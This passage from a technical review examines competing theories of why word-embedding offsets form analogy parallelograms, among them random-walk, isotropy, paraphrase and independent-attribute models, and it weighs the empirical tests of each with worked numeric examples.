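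The remaining condition, that the noise is unrelated to the axes of the embedding space, is the hardest to justify. "Queen" appears near "bee", "hive" and "honey" far more often than the shared gender ratios would predict. These departures do not cancel, because the three neighbours have similar vectors and so shift the offset in the same direction. Regression removes unsystematic noise but preserves any departure that follows a topic. The shared pattern r(x) must also lie mostly within the few hundred dimensions that the embeddings keep, or compression would shrink it along with the noise.

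### How parallel are the measured offsets?

For each relation in the mixed question set, Arora and colleagues computed the first singular vector of the offsets, the single direction that best fits them. The cosine between an offset and this direction averaged 0.51 overall, 0.58 for semantic relations and 0.46 for grammatical ones. Averages for individual relations ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. They report similar results for GloVe and word2vec.

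The shared direction is real. If the offsets were 25 random vectors in 300 dimensions, their cosines with the best-fitting direction would typically be about 0.26 in size, with mixed signs. But a cosine of 0.51 means the shared direction accounts for only about a quarter of an offset's squared length. The rest of the offset is about 1.7 times as long as the shared part. If these remainders are unrelated from one offset to another, two offsets from the same relation are about 75 degrees apart.

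This is far more noise than 7%. With a factor of 0.066, the original noise would have to be about 25 times the signal to leave this much. More likely, much of the noise is systematic, as with "queen" and "bee".

The average cosine with the second singular vector was 0.035, which Arora and colleagues take as a sign that everything outside the shared direction is like random noise. This is weak evidence because, by construction, the products of the offsets' components along the first and second directions sum to zero. If the components along the first direction are all positive and similar in size, those along the second must nearly cancel. For individual pairs they were not small, with standard deviations between 0.20 and 0.30. Cosines don't measure length, so these results bear on whether offsets are parallel, not on whether they are constant.

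Another experiment supports the idea that each offset is a noisy copy of a common direction. Arora and colleagues sorted the offsets from all the questions into 30 clusters and replaced each offset with the main direction of its cluster. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% for their own embeddings and from 70% to 80% for skip-gram. They call this cheating because it relies on the test asking about the same relation many times.

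### Are word vectors isotropic?

Arora and colleagues tested isotropy by computing the normalizer for 1,000 random directions. For their own embeddings, most values were between 0.9 and 1.1 times the mean. The values were also concentrated for other embeddings, especially GloVe and CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours.

Random directions make for a lenient test. In 300 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular axis, so even 1,000 of them can miss one unusual axis. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) proposes a stricter measure, the smallest value of the normalizer over all directions divided by the largest. It also expands the normalizer as a series:

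Z(c) = n + c·(sum of all word vectors) + ½ · (sum of (c·w)² over all words) + …

To this order, Z(c) is the same in every direction only if the word vectors average to zero and spread equally along every axis. Researchers have challenged both properties.

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, showed that SGNS embeddings do not average to zero. They trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words from Wikipedia and took the inner product of the mean vector with 400 word vectors, from very common to rare. All 400 inner products were large and positive. The embeddings therefore lie in a narrow cone, and the context vectors point the opposite way. GloVe did not show this pattern.

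The cause appears to be negative sampling. Early in training every inner product is near zero, so each random neighbour pushes a word's embedding away as strongly as the real neighbour pulls it closer. With five random neighbours for each real one, embeddings and context vectors move apart. When Mimno and Thompson increased the number of random neighbours from 1 to 15, the embeddings lined up more closely with their mean. This fits Levy and Goldberg's formula, which subtracts log k from every inner product, where k is the number of random neighbours for each real one.

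The cone rules out the random-topic model as a literal description of SGNS, but it is less of a problem for the offsets, because subtracting one embedding from another cancels any vector that all words share. The noise theorem also depends on the smallest singular value, and by that measure skip-gram did as well as Arora and colleagues' own embeddings. For both, the quadratic mean of the singular values was 3.1 times the smallest. The ratio was 1.4 for GloVe and 10.1 for CBOW.

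Korchinski and colleagues object to the assumption of equal spread. If word vectors were perfectly isotropic, the PMI table would have d identical eigenvalues, one for each dimension, but in Wikipedia the eigenvalues vary widely. The singular values above also vary widely. In a random Gaussian table with 68,430 rows and 300 columns, the smallest singular value would be about 7% below the quadratic mean, but the smallest that Arora and colleagues measured was 68% below it. Since eigenvalues of the PMI table correspond to squared singular values, the average eigenvalue was nearly ten times the smallest.

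This counts against the random cloud of words but not against the noise theorem, which needs the ratio only to be bounded, not to be close to one. Arora and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and offer a version of the theory without the random cloud. It requires only a nearly constant normalizer and well-behaved singular values, and they note that these conditions allow words to form clusters. According to *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024), strict isotropy does not allow clusters. Since words do cluster by topic, only the weaker version could be true of them. Language models are even further from isotropy. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) describes it as well established that their contextual word embeddings occupy a limited part of the space, and finds that the best degree of isotropy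 varies with the task.

The leading eigenvectors of the PMI table correspond to recognizable features of meaning, and these correlate with the relations in analogy questions. Korchinski and colleagues make the more basic objection that a theory can't explain this if it starts with a featureless cloud and adds relations afterwards. Their own model starts from word attributes instead.

### Two explanations that do without isotropy

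Korchinski and colleagues also show how compression can remove noise when the eigenvalues are unequal. Suppose every cell of a PMI table for n words contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. The largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 2σ√n, whereas the eigenvalue of a feature such as gender grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 words and σ = 1, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 200, while a feature that raises or lowers PMI by 0.5 throughout the table has an eigenvalue of 5,000. Embeddings built from the largest eigenvalues therefore keep the feature and discard most of the noise.

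Each added dimension therefore brings in a finer pattern from the co-occurrence table, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly describes. Embeddings with too few dimensions lack some of the features, while too many dimensions let noise back in. In Korchinski and colleagues' simulations, accuracy fell once the number of dimensions approached √n/σ. Both this argument and the regression argument depend on the noise in different cells being independent.

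Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that analogies need a good fit to the whole table. They argue that for a relation with m pairs, only m² + 2m entries matter, leaving aside their condition that the four points lie in a plane. For 20 pairs that is 440 entries. Adding the diagonals of each parallelogram, which replace the plane condition, raises the count to only 820 of the table's billions of entries. They also note that frequent pairs are fitted more closely and that the nearest-word search can succeed with inexact offsets. The entry counts depend on their assumption that context vectors are scaled copies of embeddings, which the SGNS cone contradicts. The point about the search holds without that assumption, and the cosines of about 0.5 support it, since vector arithmetic answered about 70% of the questions correctly with offsets that were only loosely parallel.

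### A random walk over the words themselves

Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2016), in *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces*, take a different starting point. They suppose that words already have positions in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning, and that a text jumps from word to word, with nearby words more likely to come next. In the limit of a large corpus and vocabulary, and with a suitably wide window, the log of the co-occurrence count falls in proportion to squared distance:

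−log #(w, w′) ≈ ‖w − w′‖² + a term for each word.

Arora and colleagues' formula contains the squared length of the sum of two word vectors, while Hashimoto and colleagues' contains the squared length of their difference. Expanding either gives the same cross term, w·w′, plus terms that each involve only one word. To obtain PMI itself, Hashimoto and colleagues must either assume that a vector's squared length rises with its word's log frequency, as it does in the random-topic model, or first subtract the row and column averages from the table.

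The walk over words is a less realistic account of text. An earlier version of the work, *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes* (2015), points out that a walk that lands on "the" retains no information about the text's topic, and that frequent words have to be close to all other words. It fixes both problems by adding a hidden topic that moves through the space, much as in Arora and colleagues' model. The 2016 paper presents the simple walk as a tool for studying how methods recover distances, not as a model of language.

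In this theory, compression loses nothing if the embeddings have as many dimensions as the original space. Recovering the distances also recovers any parallelograms, but the theory does not derive them. The idea of parallelograms comes from psychology, where Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a space of meanings.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested that idea without a corpus. They built embeddings for 4,845 words from a survey in which people gave the first associations that came to mind. These embeddings answered 83.3% of the semantic analogy questions but only 8.2% of the grammatical ones. Embeddings they trained on text answered 70.7% of the semantic questions and 76.9% of the grammatical ones. The researchers suggest that free associations reflect similarity of meaning but not of grammar.

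## Does paraphrase explain word analogies?

The derivations so far assume either equal probability ratios or the parallelogram itself. Other work tries to derive the parallelogram from paraphrase, a relation between meanings. This work starts from sums of word vectors, which are often close to the vector of a word that combines the meanings. For example, "Vietnam" plus "capital" is close to "Hanoi", and "man" plus "royal" is close to "king". If "king" means what "man" and "royal" mean together, and "queen" means what "woman" and "royal" mean together, then subtracting one sum from the other cancels "royal" and gives the analogy.

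### Adding vectors when all words are equally common

In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) made this idea precise for the skip-gram softmax. Let S be a set of m words w₁, …, w_m, and let p(c|S) be the probability of the word c in a window where all of them appear. A word paraphrases S if it predicts the same surrounding words, so that p(c|word) = p(c|S) for every c. Since this will never hold exactly, they look for the vector that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

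Skip-gram treats the words in a window as independent of one another once c is known. With Bayes' rule, this gives

p(c|S) ∝ p(c)^(1−m) · p(c|w₁) · … · p(c|w_m).

In the softmax, each p(c|wᵢ) is proportional to exp(wᵢ·c), so

p(c|S) ∝ p(c)^(1−m) · exp( (w₁ + … + w_m)·c ).

If all words are equally common, the factor p(c)^(1−m) is constant. The remaining expression is the softmax distribution of a word whose embedding is w₁ + … + w_m, so the sum of the embeddings is a perfect paraphrase.

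Word frequencies in real text are very far from equal. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word is about 10,000 times rarer than the most common one. For a set of two words, the factor is 1/p(c), and it differs between those two neighbours by the same 10,000. Gittens and colleagues themselves call the assumption unrealistic. Without it, they prove only that the paraphrase must have the same average context vector as the set,

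Σ p(c|paraphrase) c = Σ p(c|S) c,

which is a system of non-linear equations whose solution is generally not the sum. They do point to one piece of indirect support. Mikolov and colleagues found that addition works better when they change the training text to make word frequencies more equal.

To get from sums to analogies, suppose that "king" paraphrases {man, R} and "queen" paraphrases {woman, R}, where R stands for royalty. Then king = man + R and queen = woman + R, so queen = king − man + woman. R cancels, so it need not be a real word. But the argument assumes that R is the same in both paraphrases, much as the ratio theorem assumes equal ratios.

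The problem with frequencies comes from the softmax, not from the idea of paraphrase. Dividing the first formula by p(c) and taking logs gives

log [ p(c|S) / p(c) ] = PMI(w₁, c) + … + PMI(w_m, c) + constant,

whatever the word frequencies are. Vectors that fit PMI, as SGNS vectors do, should therefore add up without the assumption of equal frequencies. Allen (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, criticizes Gittens and colleagues for overlooking negative sampling. Allen has two other objections. Words in a window are not really independent given c, and the word with the smallest divergence from S may still be a poor match.

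### An exact identity with three errors

Allen and Hospedales drop the independence assumption and keep track of the errors this introduces. For a word w* and a set S, they define the paraphrase error at each neighbour c as

ρ(c) = log [ p(c|w*) / p(c|S) ].

The word paraphrases the set if ρ(c) is small for every c. The two need not be equally common. Two further errors measure how far the words in S depend on each other:

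- the conditional-dependence error, σ(S, c) = log [ p(S|c) / (p(w₁|c) · … · p(w_m|c)) ]
- the mutual-dependence error, τ(S) = log [ p(S) / (p(w₁) · … · p(w_m)) ].

Here p(S) is the probability that all the words in S appear in the same window, and p(S|c) is that probability for windows around c. The first error is zero if the words are independent given c, and the second is zero if they are independent overall.

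To derive the identity, treat S as if it were a single word, with PMI(S, c) = log [ p(c|S) / p(c) ]. The definition of ρ then gives

PMI(w*, c) = PMI(S, c) + ρ(c).

By Bayes' rule, PMI(S, c) also equals log [ p(S|c) / p(S) ]. Writing p(S|c) and p(S) as products of single-word probabilities, each corrected by its dependence error, gives

PMI(S, c) = PMI(w₁, c) + … + PMI(w_m, c) + σ(S, c) − τ(S).

Combining the two equations,

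PMI(w*, c) = PMI(w₁, c) + … + PMI(w_m, c) + ρ(c) + σ(S, c) − τ(S).

This is true of any word and any set, even "king" and {bicycle, Tuesday}, as long as no probability is zero. For a bad paraphrase, the errors are large. Whether they are small for good paraphrases is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they are not. Allen's thesis describes earlier work by Paperno and Baroni (2016), who derived a similar identity for two-word phrases. For adjective–noun phrases, the correction was negative in 92% of the examples they examined, so adding the two words' PMI values usually overestimated the phrase's PMI.

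### From paraphrases to analogies

The identity extends to two sets of words, A and B. With ρ(c) = log [ p(c|B) / p(c|A) ], expanding PMI(A, c) and PMI(B, c) in the same way gives

sum of PMI over B = sum of PMI over A + ρ(c) + σ(A, c) − σ(B, c) − τ(A) + τ(B).

Allen and Hospedales then reinterpret a paraphrase as a transformation of one word into another. If "king" paraphrases {man, royal}, then adding "royal" transforms "man" into "king". Words can also be subtracted. In general, one word transforms into another if the first word together with the added words paraphrases the second word together with the subtracted words. They define "man is to king as woman is to queen" to mean that the same additions and subtractions transform "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen".

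The words to add and subtract are easy to find, because every pair has a trivial transformation. For example, adding "queen" and subtracting "woman" transforms "woman" into "queen", since {woman, queen} paraphrases itself. Allen and Hospedales argue that words that work for one pair of an analogy work for all its pairs. If so, the same addition and subtraction must transform "man" into "king", so {man, queen} must paraphrase {king, woman}.

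They acknowledge that this last step holds only up to dependence error. If the dependence errors are large, {man, queen} could be a poor paraphrase of {king, woman} even if "king" is a good paraphrase of {man, royal} and "queen" of {woman, royal}.

### King and queen, term by term

With A = {king, woman} and B = {man, queen}, the identity becomes

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(A, c) − σ(B, c) − τ(A) + τ(B).

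In this example, the neighbour c is "throne". The counts below are invented for a corpus of a million windows, 1,000 of which have "throne" in the middle.

| Words in the window | All windows | Windows around "throne" |
|---|---|---|
| king | 2,000 | 40 |
| woman | 5,000 | 10 |
| man | 10,000 | 20 |
| queen | 1,000 | 20 |
| king and woman | 40 | 2 |
| man and queen | 30 | 3 |

"King" appears in 0.2% of all windows but in 4% of those around "throne", so its PMI with "throne" is log 20. The PMI of "queen" is also log 20, and "man" and "woman" both have log 2. For this neighbour, then, queen = king − man + woman holds exactly, and the five error terms must add up to zero:

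| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | log [ (3/30) / (2/40) ] = log 2 | 0.69 |
| σ(A) | log [ 0.002 / (0.04 × 0.01) ] = log 5 | 1.61 |
| σ(B) | log [ 0.003 / (0.02 × 0.02) ] = log 7.5 | 2.01 |
| τ(A) | log [ 0.00004 / (0.002 × 0.005) ] = log 4 | 1.39 |
| τ(B) | log [ 0.00003 / (0.01 × 0.001) ] = log 3 | 1.10 |

The terms cancel, since 0.69 + 1.61 − 2.01 − 1.39 + 1.10 = 0. The parallelogram is exact in this coordinate even though the paraphrase is off by a factor of two.

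Suppose "king" and "woman" appear together around "throne" in four windows instead of two, with all other counts unchanged. The paraphrase error falls to zero, σ(A) rises from log 5 to log 10, and the total is still zero. The paraphrase is now perfect at this neighbour, but no PMI value has changed.

This happens for any counts. The probabilities p(A|c) and p(A) enter the paraphrase error with one sign and the dependence errors with the other, so they always cancel, and so do p(B|c) and p(B). What remains is

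log [ p(c|queen) · p(c|man) / (p(c|king) · p(c|woman)) ],

which is the departure from equal probability ratios. It contains no counts of three words together. SGNS could not use such counts anyway, because it trains on pairs. The identity is therefore a way of rewriting the ratio condition. To explain why the ratios are equal, one would also have to show that the errors are small, or that they cancel for some reason to do with meaning.

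Allen and Hospedales give a reason to expect some cancellation in analogies. When a single word paraphrases a set, σ and τ are different kinds of quantity, so they would cancel only by chance. In an analogy, each appears twice with opposite signs, so the errors cancel if "king" and "woman" depend on each other in the same way as "man" and "queen". Their proof that this can happen uses the trivial analogy "man is to king as man is to king", in which the two sets are identical, so it does not show that cancellation is typical.

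They also plot the errors for the king and queen analogy, using text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. The errors have a smaller sum for "queen" than for other words. But this sum is by definition the gap between the candidate word and king − man + woman, so the plot only confirms that "queen" is the nearest word.

### From PMI rows to embeddings

The identity applies to rows of the PMI table. Allen and Hospedales carry it over to embeddings by assuming that the map from rows to embeddings preserves addition. This is exactly true if training fits the PMI table by least squares. For fixed context vectors, each embedding is then

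w = C†·(PMI row of w),

where C† is the pseudo-inverse of the table of context vectors. C† is the same for every word, and multiplying by it preserves sums and differences. It also discards every part of the error that lies outside a few hundred dimensions. Embeddings can therefore form a parallelogram even when the PMI rows do not.

The map is not linear for SGNS, which does not use least squares. Allen and Hospedales do not show that it is close enough to linear, which they leave outside the scope of their paper. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked this on text8 by comparing the word2vec embeddings of the 10,000 most common words with the results of the linear formula. The correlation averaged 0.643, and for "king" it was 0.825. They conclude that the relation may be linear enough for the argument, though a correlation of 0.643 leaves more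 than half of the variance unexplained.

An experiment in Allen's thesis compared the least-squares and word2vec objectives using 500-dimensional embeddings trained on text8. Accuracy on analogy questions was 42.5% with least squares and 28.3% with the word2vec objective. One would expect this gap if the parallelograms are already in the PMI rows and the non-linear map distorts them. However, Levy and Goldberg's equal-weight factorization did worse than SGNS on grammatical questions with a much larger corpus.

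SGNS also subtracts log k from every PMI value. The sum man + royal includes this shift twice, but "king" includes it only once, so the sum is too low by log k in every coordinate. For k = 5, this makes every probability ratio too small by a factor of five. For a sum of m words, the discrepancy is (m − 1) log k. The shifts cancel in an analogy, as in the ratio theorem, because each side has two words, king + woman and man + queen. The shift should therefore make simple sums less accurate in SGNS embeddings without affecting analogies.

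### Are the paraphrases real?

Fournier and Dunbar then measured the error terms. They trained 500-dimensional SGNS embeddings on text8 with settings that keep training close to a direct factorization of PMI, including k = 1, which makes the shift zero. Their analogies came from BATS, a large set covering inflections, word formation, dictionary relations such as category and part, and general knowledge.

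The first obstacle was that only 16% of the word pairs the theory requires, such as "king" and "woman", ever appeared together within a five-word window. For the other 84%, p(A) or p(B) is zero in the corpus, so the errors are undefined. Yet embeddings trained with the same window performed as well as expected on BATS.

Where the errors were defined, Fournier and Dunbar computed them for all 71,290 words in the vocabulary and took the length of each error vector. The average lengths for 30 categories of analogy ranged from 97 to 432 for the paraphrase error and from 514 to 1,302 for the four dependence errors combined. The paraphrase error was smaller in every category, but the dependence errors were far from cancelling.

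These lengths are hard to interpret. Many logarithms were still infinite, and Fournier and Dunbar replaced them with plus or minus 34.5, the magnitude of the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵. Just 26 such values among the 71,290 coordinates give a length of about 177, which is the paraphrase error they report for one category. The lengths may therefore mostly reflect neighbours for which one pair of words has data and the other has none. The mutual-dependence terms also have opposite signs in two of the paper's formulas. If the computation used the wrong sign, the dependence errors could be much too large.

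Their main test does not depend on that sign. For each analogy, they took one pair, such as {king, woman}, and ranked all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words by how closely they paraphrase it. If paraphrase explained the analogy, {man, queen} would rank near the top. The correct pair's average rank was between 1 million and 20 million in 27 of the 30 categories. The best category average was about 727,000 and the worst about 52 million. The correct pair still ranked very poorly when they considered only pairs containing at least one of the right words.

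A random pair would rank about 50 millionth on average, so in most categories the true partner was a better paraphrase than chance. But millions of other pairs were even better, whereas vector arithmetic often picks the right word out of the whole vocabulary.

Sparse data may have made the ranks worse. Fournier and Dunbar kept only the positive values in the table they used for ranking and compared pairs by Euclidean distance. By that measure, a pair with almost no data can be closer to {king, woman} than a pair that has plenty of data but matches only partly.

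### Would more text rescue the explanation?

Allen and Hospedales anticipated the problem of missing data by assuming that the corpus and the window are large enough for all the relevant probabilities to be above zero. This is reasonable for language in general, since people do write sentences with "king" and "woman" a few words apart. In a much larger corpus, most of the errors would be defined, and the true partners might rank far higher. Fournier and Dunbar's ranks therefore do not settle how good these paraphrases are in English as a whole. Widening the window is a weaker defence because it also changes the pair counts, and thus the embeddings that the theory is supposed to explain.

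More text would not change the text8 result, however. The embeddings performed as expected even though most of the word pairs never shared a window in the training text. SGNS must have learned the analogies from the counts of each word with its neighbours, as the cancellation of the three-word terms also implies. Even if {man, queen} were a good paraphrase of {king, woman} in a larger corpus, that could affect the embeddings only through those counts.

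Allen's discussion of the paper's impact and limitations in the 2022 thesis is relevant to Fournier and Dunbar's test, though it doesn't mention it. Allen stresses that the identities hold for any words, and considers the errors problematic to compute because counts of three words are so sparse. Allen also concedes that the errors do not explain why vector arithmetic works better for some kinds of relation than others, a question that Allen and colleagues approach elsewhere by classifying relations.

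Allen adds that exact parallelograms are unlikely because they require strong independence conditions. Independence would help, but it isn't necessary. In the "throne" example, none of the five terms is close to zero, yet the parallelogram is exact because the ratios are equal.

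## Why would independent word attributes produce parallelograms?

Korchinski and colleagues explain equal ratios using an idea from psychology, that a list of features can describe a word. In their model, each word is a list of attributes, such as male or female, royal or common, noun or adjective. Each attribute affects which words appear nearby, and its effect does not depend on the word's other attributes. Equal ratios and constant offsets both follow from this.

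### One factor for each attribute

In the simplest version, every attribute has two values, +1 and −1, so a word i is a list of d signs, α₁(i) to α_d(i). There are 2^d such lists, and the model initially assumes that each of them is a word. It describes the normalized co-occurrence

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)),

whose logarithm is PMI, as a product with one factor for each attribute:

M(i, j) = m₁(α₁(i), α₁(j)) · … · m_d(α_d(i), α_d(j)).

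Each factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. If the attribute's two possible values are equally common, the factor is 1 + s when the words agree and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute, between 0 and 1. If one value is rarer, the factors have to change so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The factor is then 1 + s for two words with the rare value, 1 + q²s for two with the common value and 1 − qs for one of each, where q is the frequency of the rare value divided by that of the common one.

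"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so for any neighbour c, every factor except the one for gender cancels in M(king, c)/M(queen, c). This ratio equals p(c|king)/p(c|queen). "Man" and "woman" also differ only in gender, so their ratio reduces to the same factor and the ratio condition holds.

### From a product to a sum

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of d terms. For two signs a and b, each term has at most three different values (both positive, both negative, or mixed), so three coefficients are enough to write it as

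log m_k(a, b) = κ_k + η_k(a + b) + γ_k·ab.

Adding up the terms gives

log M(i, j) = Σ [ κ_k + η_k(α_k(i) + α_k(j)) + γ_k·α_k(i)·α_k(j) ], with the sum over the d attributes.

Every row of this table is a combination of the same d + 1 rows. One is all ones, and each of the others lists the value of one attribute for every word. The table therefore has rank at most d + 1. With ten attributes, for example, the table covers 1,024 words and has about a million cells, but its rank is at most 11.

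The eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues are combinations of the same d + 1 rows. Korchinski and colleagues build embeddings from these eigenvectors, so each coordinate of a word's embedding is affine in the attributes: it equals a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute. Changing a word's gender therefore shifts each coordinate by an amount that doesn't depend on the word, and all gender offsets have the same direction and length, however strong or weak the other attributes are.

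The ratio theorem required enough dimensions to fit the whole PMI table. In this model, d + 1 dimensions are enough, and offsets remain exactly equal even with fewer, because each eigenvector is affine on its own. However, using fewer dimensions can remove an attribute, so that two words that differ only in that attribute get the same embedding.

### A case with two attributes

Suppose the only attributes are gender, with strength 0.5, and royalty, with strength 0.2. "King" and "man" agree on gender and differ on royalty, so their normalized co-occurrence is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The full table is

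| M | king | man | queen | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| man | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| queen | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

After taking logarithms, king − queen and man − woman are both (ln 3, ln 3, −ln 3, −ln 3). Without logarithms, the rows give

- king − queen = (1.2, 0.8, −1.2, −0.8)
- man − woman = (0.8, 1.2, −0.8, −1.2).

The raw offsets differ because subtraction does not remove the royalty factor. The gender factors, 1.5 and 0.5, differ by 1, and the royalty factor multiplies that difference by 1.2 if the neighbour shares the pair's rank and by 0.8 if it does not. Taking logarithms turns the royalty factor into an added term, which subtraction cancels.

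Embeddings built from M can still form a parallelogram if they have the right number of dimensions. M has four eigenvectors. One is constant, one follows gender, one follows royalty, and the fourth follows the product of the two, with one sign for "king" and "woman" and the other for "man" and "queen". Their eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4. With the first two, "king" and "man" coincide. With three, the four words form an exact parallelogram:

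- king = (1, 0.71, 0.45) and queen = (1, −0.71, 0.45)
- man = (1, 0.71, −0.45) and woman = (1, −0.71, −0.45).

The fourth coordinate is 0.32 for "king" and "woman" and −0.32 for "man" and "queen". The two gender offsets become (0, 1.41, 0, 0.63) and (0, 1.41, 0, −0.63), which are 48 degrees apart. King − man + woman is now closer to "woman" than to "queen".

### When does the raw table work?

With more attributes, M has an eigenvector for every combination of them. If the values of each attribute are equally common, each eigenvalue is 2^d times the product of the strengths in its combination. Korchinski and colleagues conclude that raw M produces nearly perfect analogies only if the strengths are small and similar and the embeddings have at most d + 1 dimensions.

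The strengths have to be similar because the embeddings take the largest eigenvalues first. If three attributes have strengths 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the product of the first two is 0.56, so their product pattern enters the embedding before the third attribute does. At that point, words that differ only in the third attribute are still indistinguishable, while the offsets for the first two are already unequal.

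Korchinski and colleagues simulated a language with eight attributes. When all the strengths were close to 0.5, raw M gave perfect accuracy at 9 dimensions, which cover the constant and the single attributes, and again at 37, which add all products of two attributes. At 37 dimensions, two offsets that should be equal are about 39 degrees apart, but accuracy is still perfect because the right word is the nearest. When the strengths varied widely between 0 and 1, raw M typically did not reach 100% at any number of dimensions, and its accuracy fell as the number grew. Log M reached 100% at eight dimensions for any distribution of strengths.

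The model thus explains why the logarithm works better than the raw ratio on Wikipedia. In that comparison, Korchinski and colleagues made a small but important correction by adding 0.01 to each ratio before taking its logarithm, which gives a pair that never appears together a value of −4.6 instead of minus infinity.

### Noise and missing words

With a large vocabulary, independent noise in the PMI table does little harm, because the noise's eigenvalues are far smaller than those of the attributes. Korchinski and colleagues tested this by multiplying every co-occurrence probability by a random factor. Even with noise of about 1 in the logarithm, which makes a typical cell wrong by a factor of nearly three, log M could give excellent accuracy. Noise can mix the eigenvectors of two attributes of nearly equal strength, but any mixture is still affine in the attributes, so the parallelograms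 remain.

The model assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, but no English verb, for example, is both royal and feminine. Removing a word from the model only deletes its row and column, and the rest of the table is still a sum of attribute terms with rank at most d + 1. The remaining pairs therefore keep their equal offsets as long as the embeddings have enough dimensions. In smaller embeddings, pruning could disrupt the offsets by changing the order of the eigenvalues, but Korchinski and colleagues show that random pruning only rescales the eigenvalues, provided that the remaining words far outnumber the attributes. They simulated 12 attributes and kept 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removes almost 98% of the table's cells. With moderate noise added, accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions.

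The gaps in real vocabularies are not random, because gender applies to people and animals, and tense to verbs. Korchinski and colleagues sketch a version of the model with a third, neutral value for words to which an attribute does not apply. To a first approximation, this does not change the eigenvalue of the contrast between +1 and −1. Equal offsets do not require attributes to have only two values anyway, since a sum of separate terms cancels in the same way for any number of values.

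### Removing the pairs of a relation

If an offset comes from a word's relation to the whole vocabulary, it should not matter much whether "king" ever appears near "queen". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (2020). For each relation, they removed from the training text every sentence that contained both words of any pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", then trained new CBOW embeddings. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation, such as "king" and "woman" or "Lisbon" and "Tokyo".

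The table gives accuracy for embeddings trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia.

| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitals of common countries | 61.9% | 54.6% | 55.5% |
| capitals of the world | 66.8% | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| currency | 31.4% | 28.5% | 25.3% |
| city in state | 19.7% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| family (gender) | 78.1% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| nationality adjectives | 95.9% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
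| average | 59.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% |

On 20 relations from BATS, the average fell from 21.7% to 19.3% and 20.3%, so most of the regularity does not come from examples of the relation. Chiang and colleagues suggest it comes from features of the individual words. Text about Madrid would still describe a busy city with government buildings even if it never mentioned Spain.

In the table, accuracy fell most on world capitals. In embeddings trained on a different corpus, a 3-billion-word collection of web pages called UMBC, "Madrid" ranked fifth after the removal as an answer to "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?" The top two answers were "Barcelona" and "Valencia". The offset still led from the country to its large cities, but the embeddings had lost some of the information that distinguishes the capital.

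Deleting sentences also deletes other evidence about the words in them. On UMBC, Chiang and colleagues therefore replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. For a relation between famous people and their occupations, strict removal cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%, but accuracy was 34.9% with replacement text, so most of the drop was due to lost text. Replacement helped little for the gender relation, where accuracy fell from 91.1% to 69.8% without it and to 72.9% with it. Gendered words appear together so often that strict removal deleted 2.8 million sentences, and their direct co-occurrences seem to contribute to accuracy.

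Two of the earlier explanations do not easily account for these results. The csPMI theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues relies mainly on how often the words of an analogy occur near each other, and the paraphrase account needs windows that contain both "king" and "woman". Strict removal deletes every sentence with either kind of evidence, yet most of the accuracy remains. The ratio condition fits the results better because it compares how the words co-occur with every word in the vocabulary, and removal affects only a few of those co-occurrences.

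According to Korchinski and colleagues, the analogies survive because the change is small. In a table for n words, setting the PMI between each word and its opposite-gender partner to zero changes only n of the n² cells. They show that this shifts the eigenvalues by an amount that grows at most with √n, while the attribute eigenvalues grow with n. The shift is in fact limited even more tightly, because with only one changed cell in each row, no eigenvalue can shift by more than the largest PMI removed. In their Wikipedia table, removing the pairs of a relation reduced accuracy only slightly, although the leftover disturbance spoiled analogies in embeddings with many dimensions.

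Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on the names of the months in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). In a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words, they set all co-occurrences between months to the level expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The embeddings still had the months in calendar order. Seasonal words such as "ski" supply the missing information, since they appear more often with "December" than with "August". A table with only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a table with only the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

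### Which statistic does word2vec factorize?

Under the attribute model, embeddings should come from log M, but log M computed from real text contains infinite values. Karkada and colleagues found that factorizing PMI directly into 200 dimensions gave 8.4% accuracy on the mixed questions, against 68.0% for word2vec trained on the same 2 billion words of Wikipedia. Positive PMI reached 50.6%. Rare pairs have very large negative PMI values, and a least-squares fit mainly reduces the error on those pairs.

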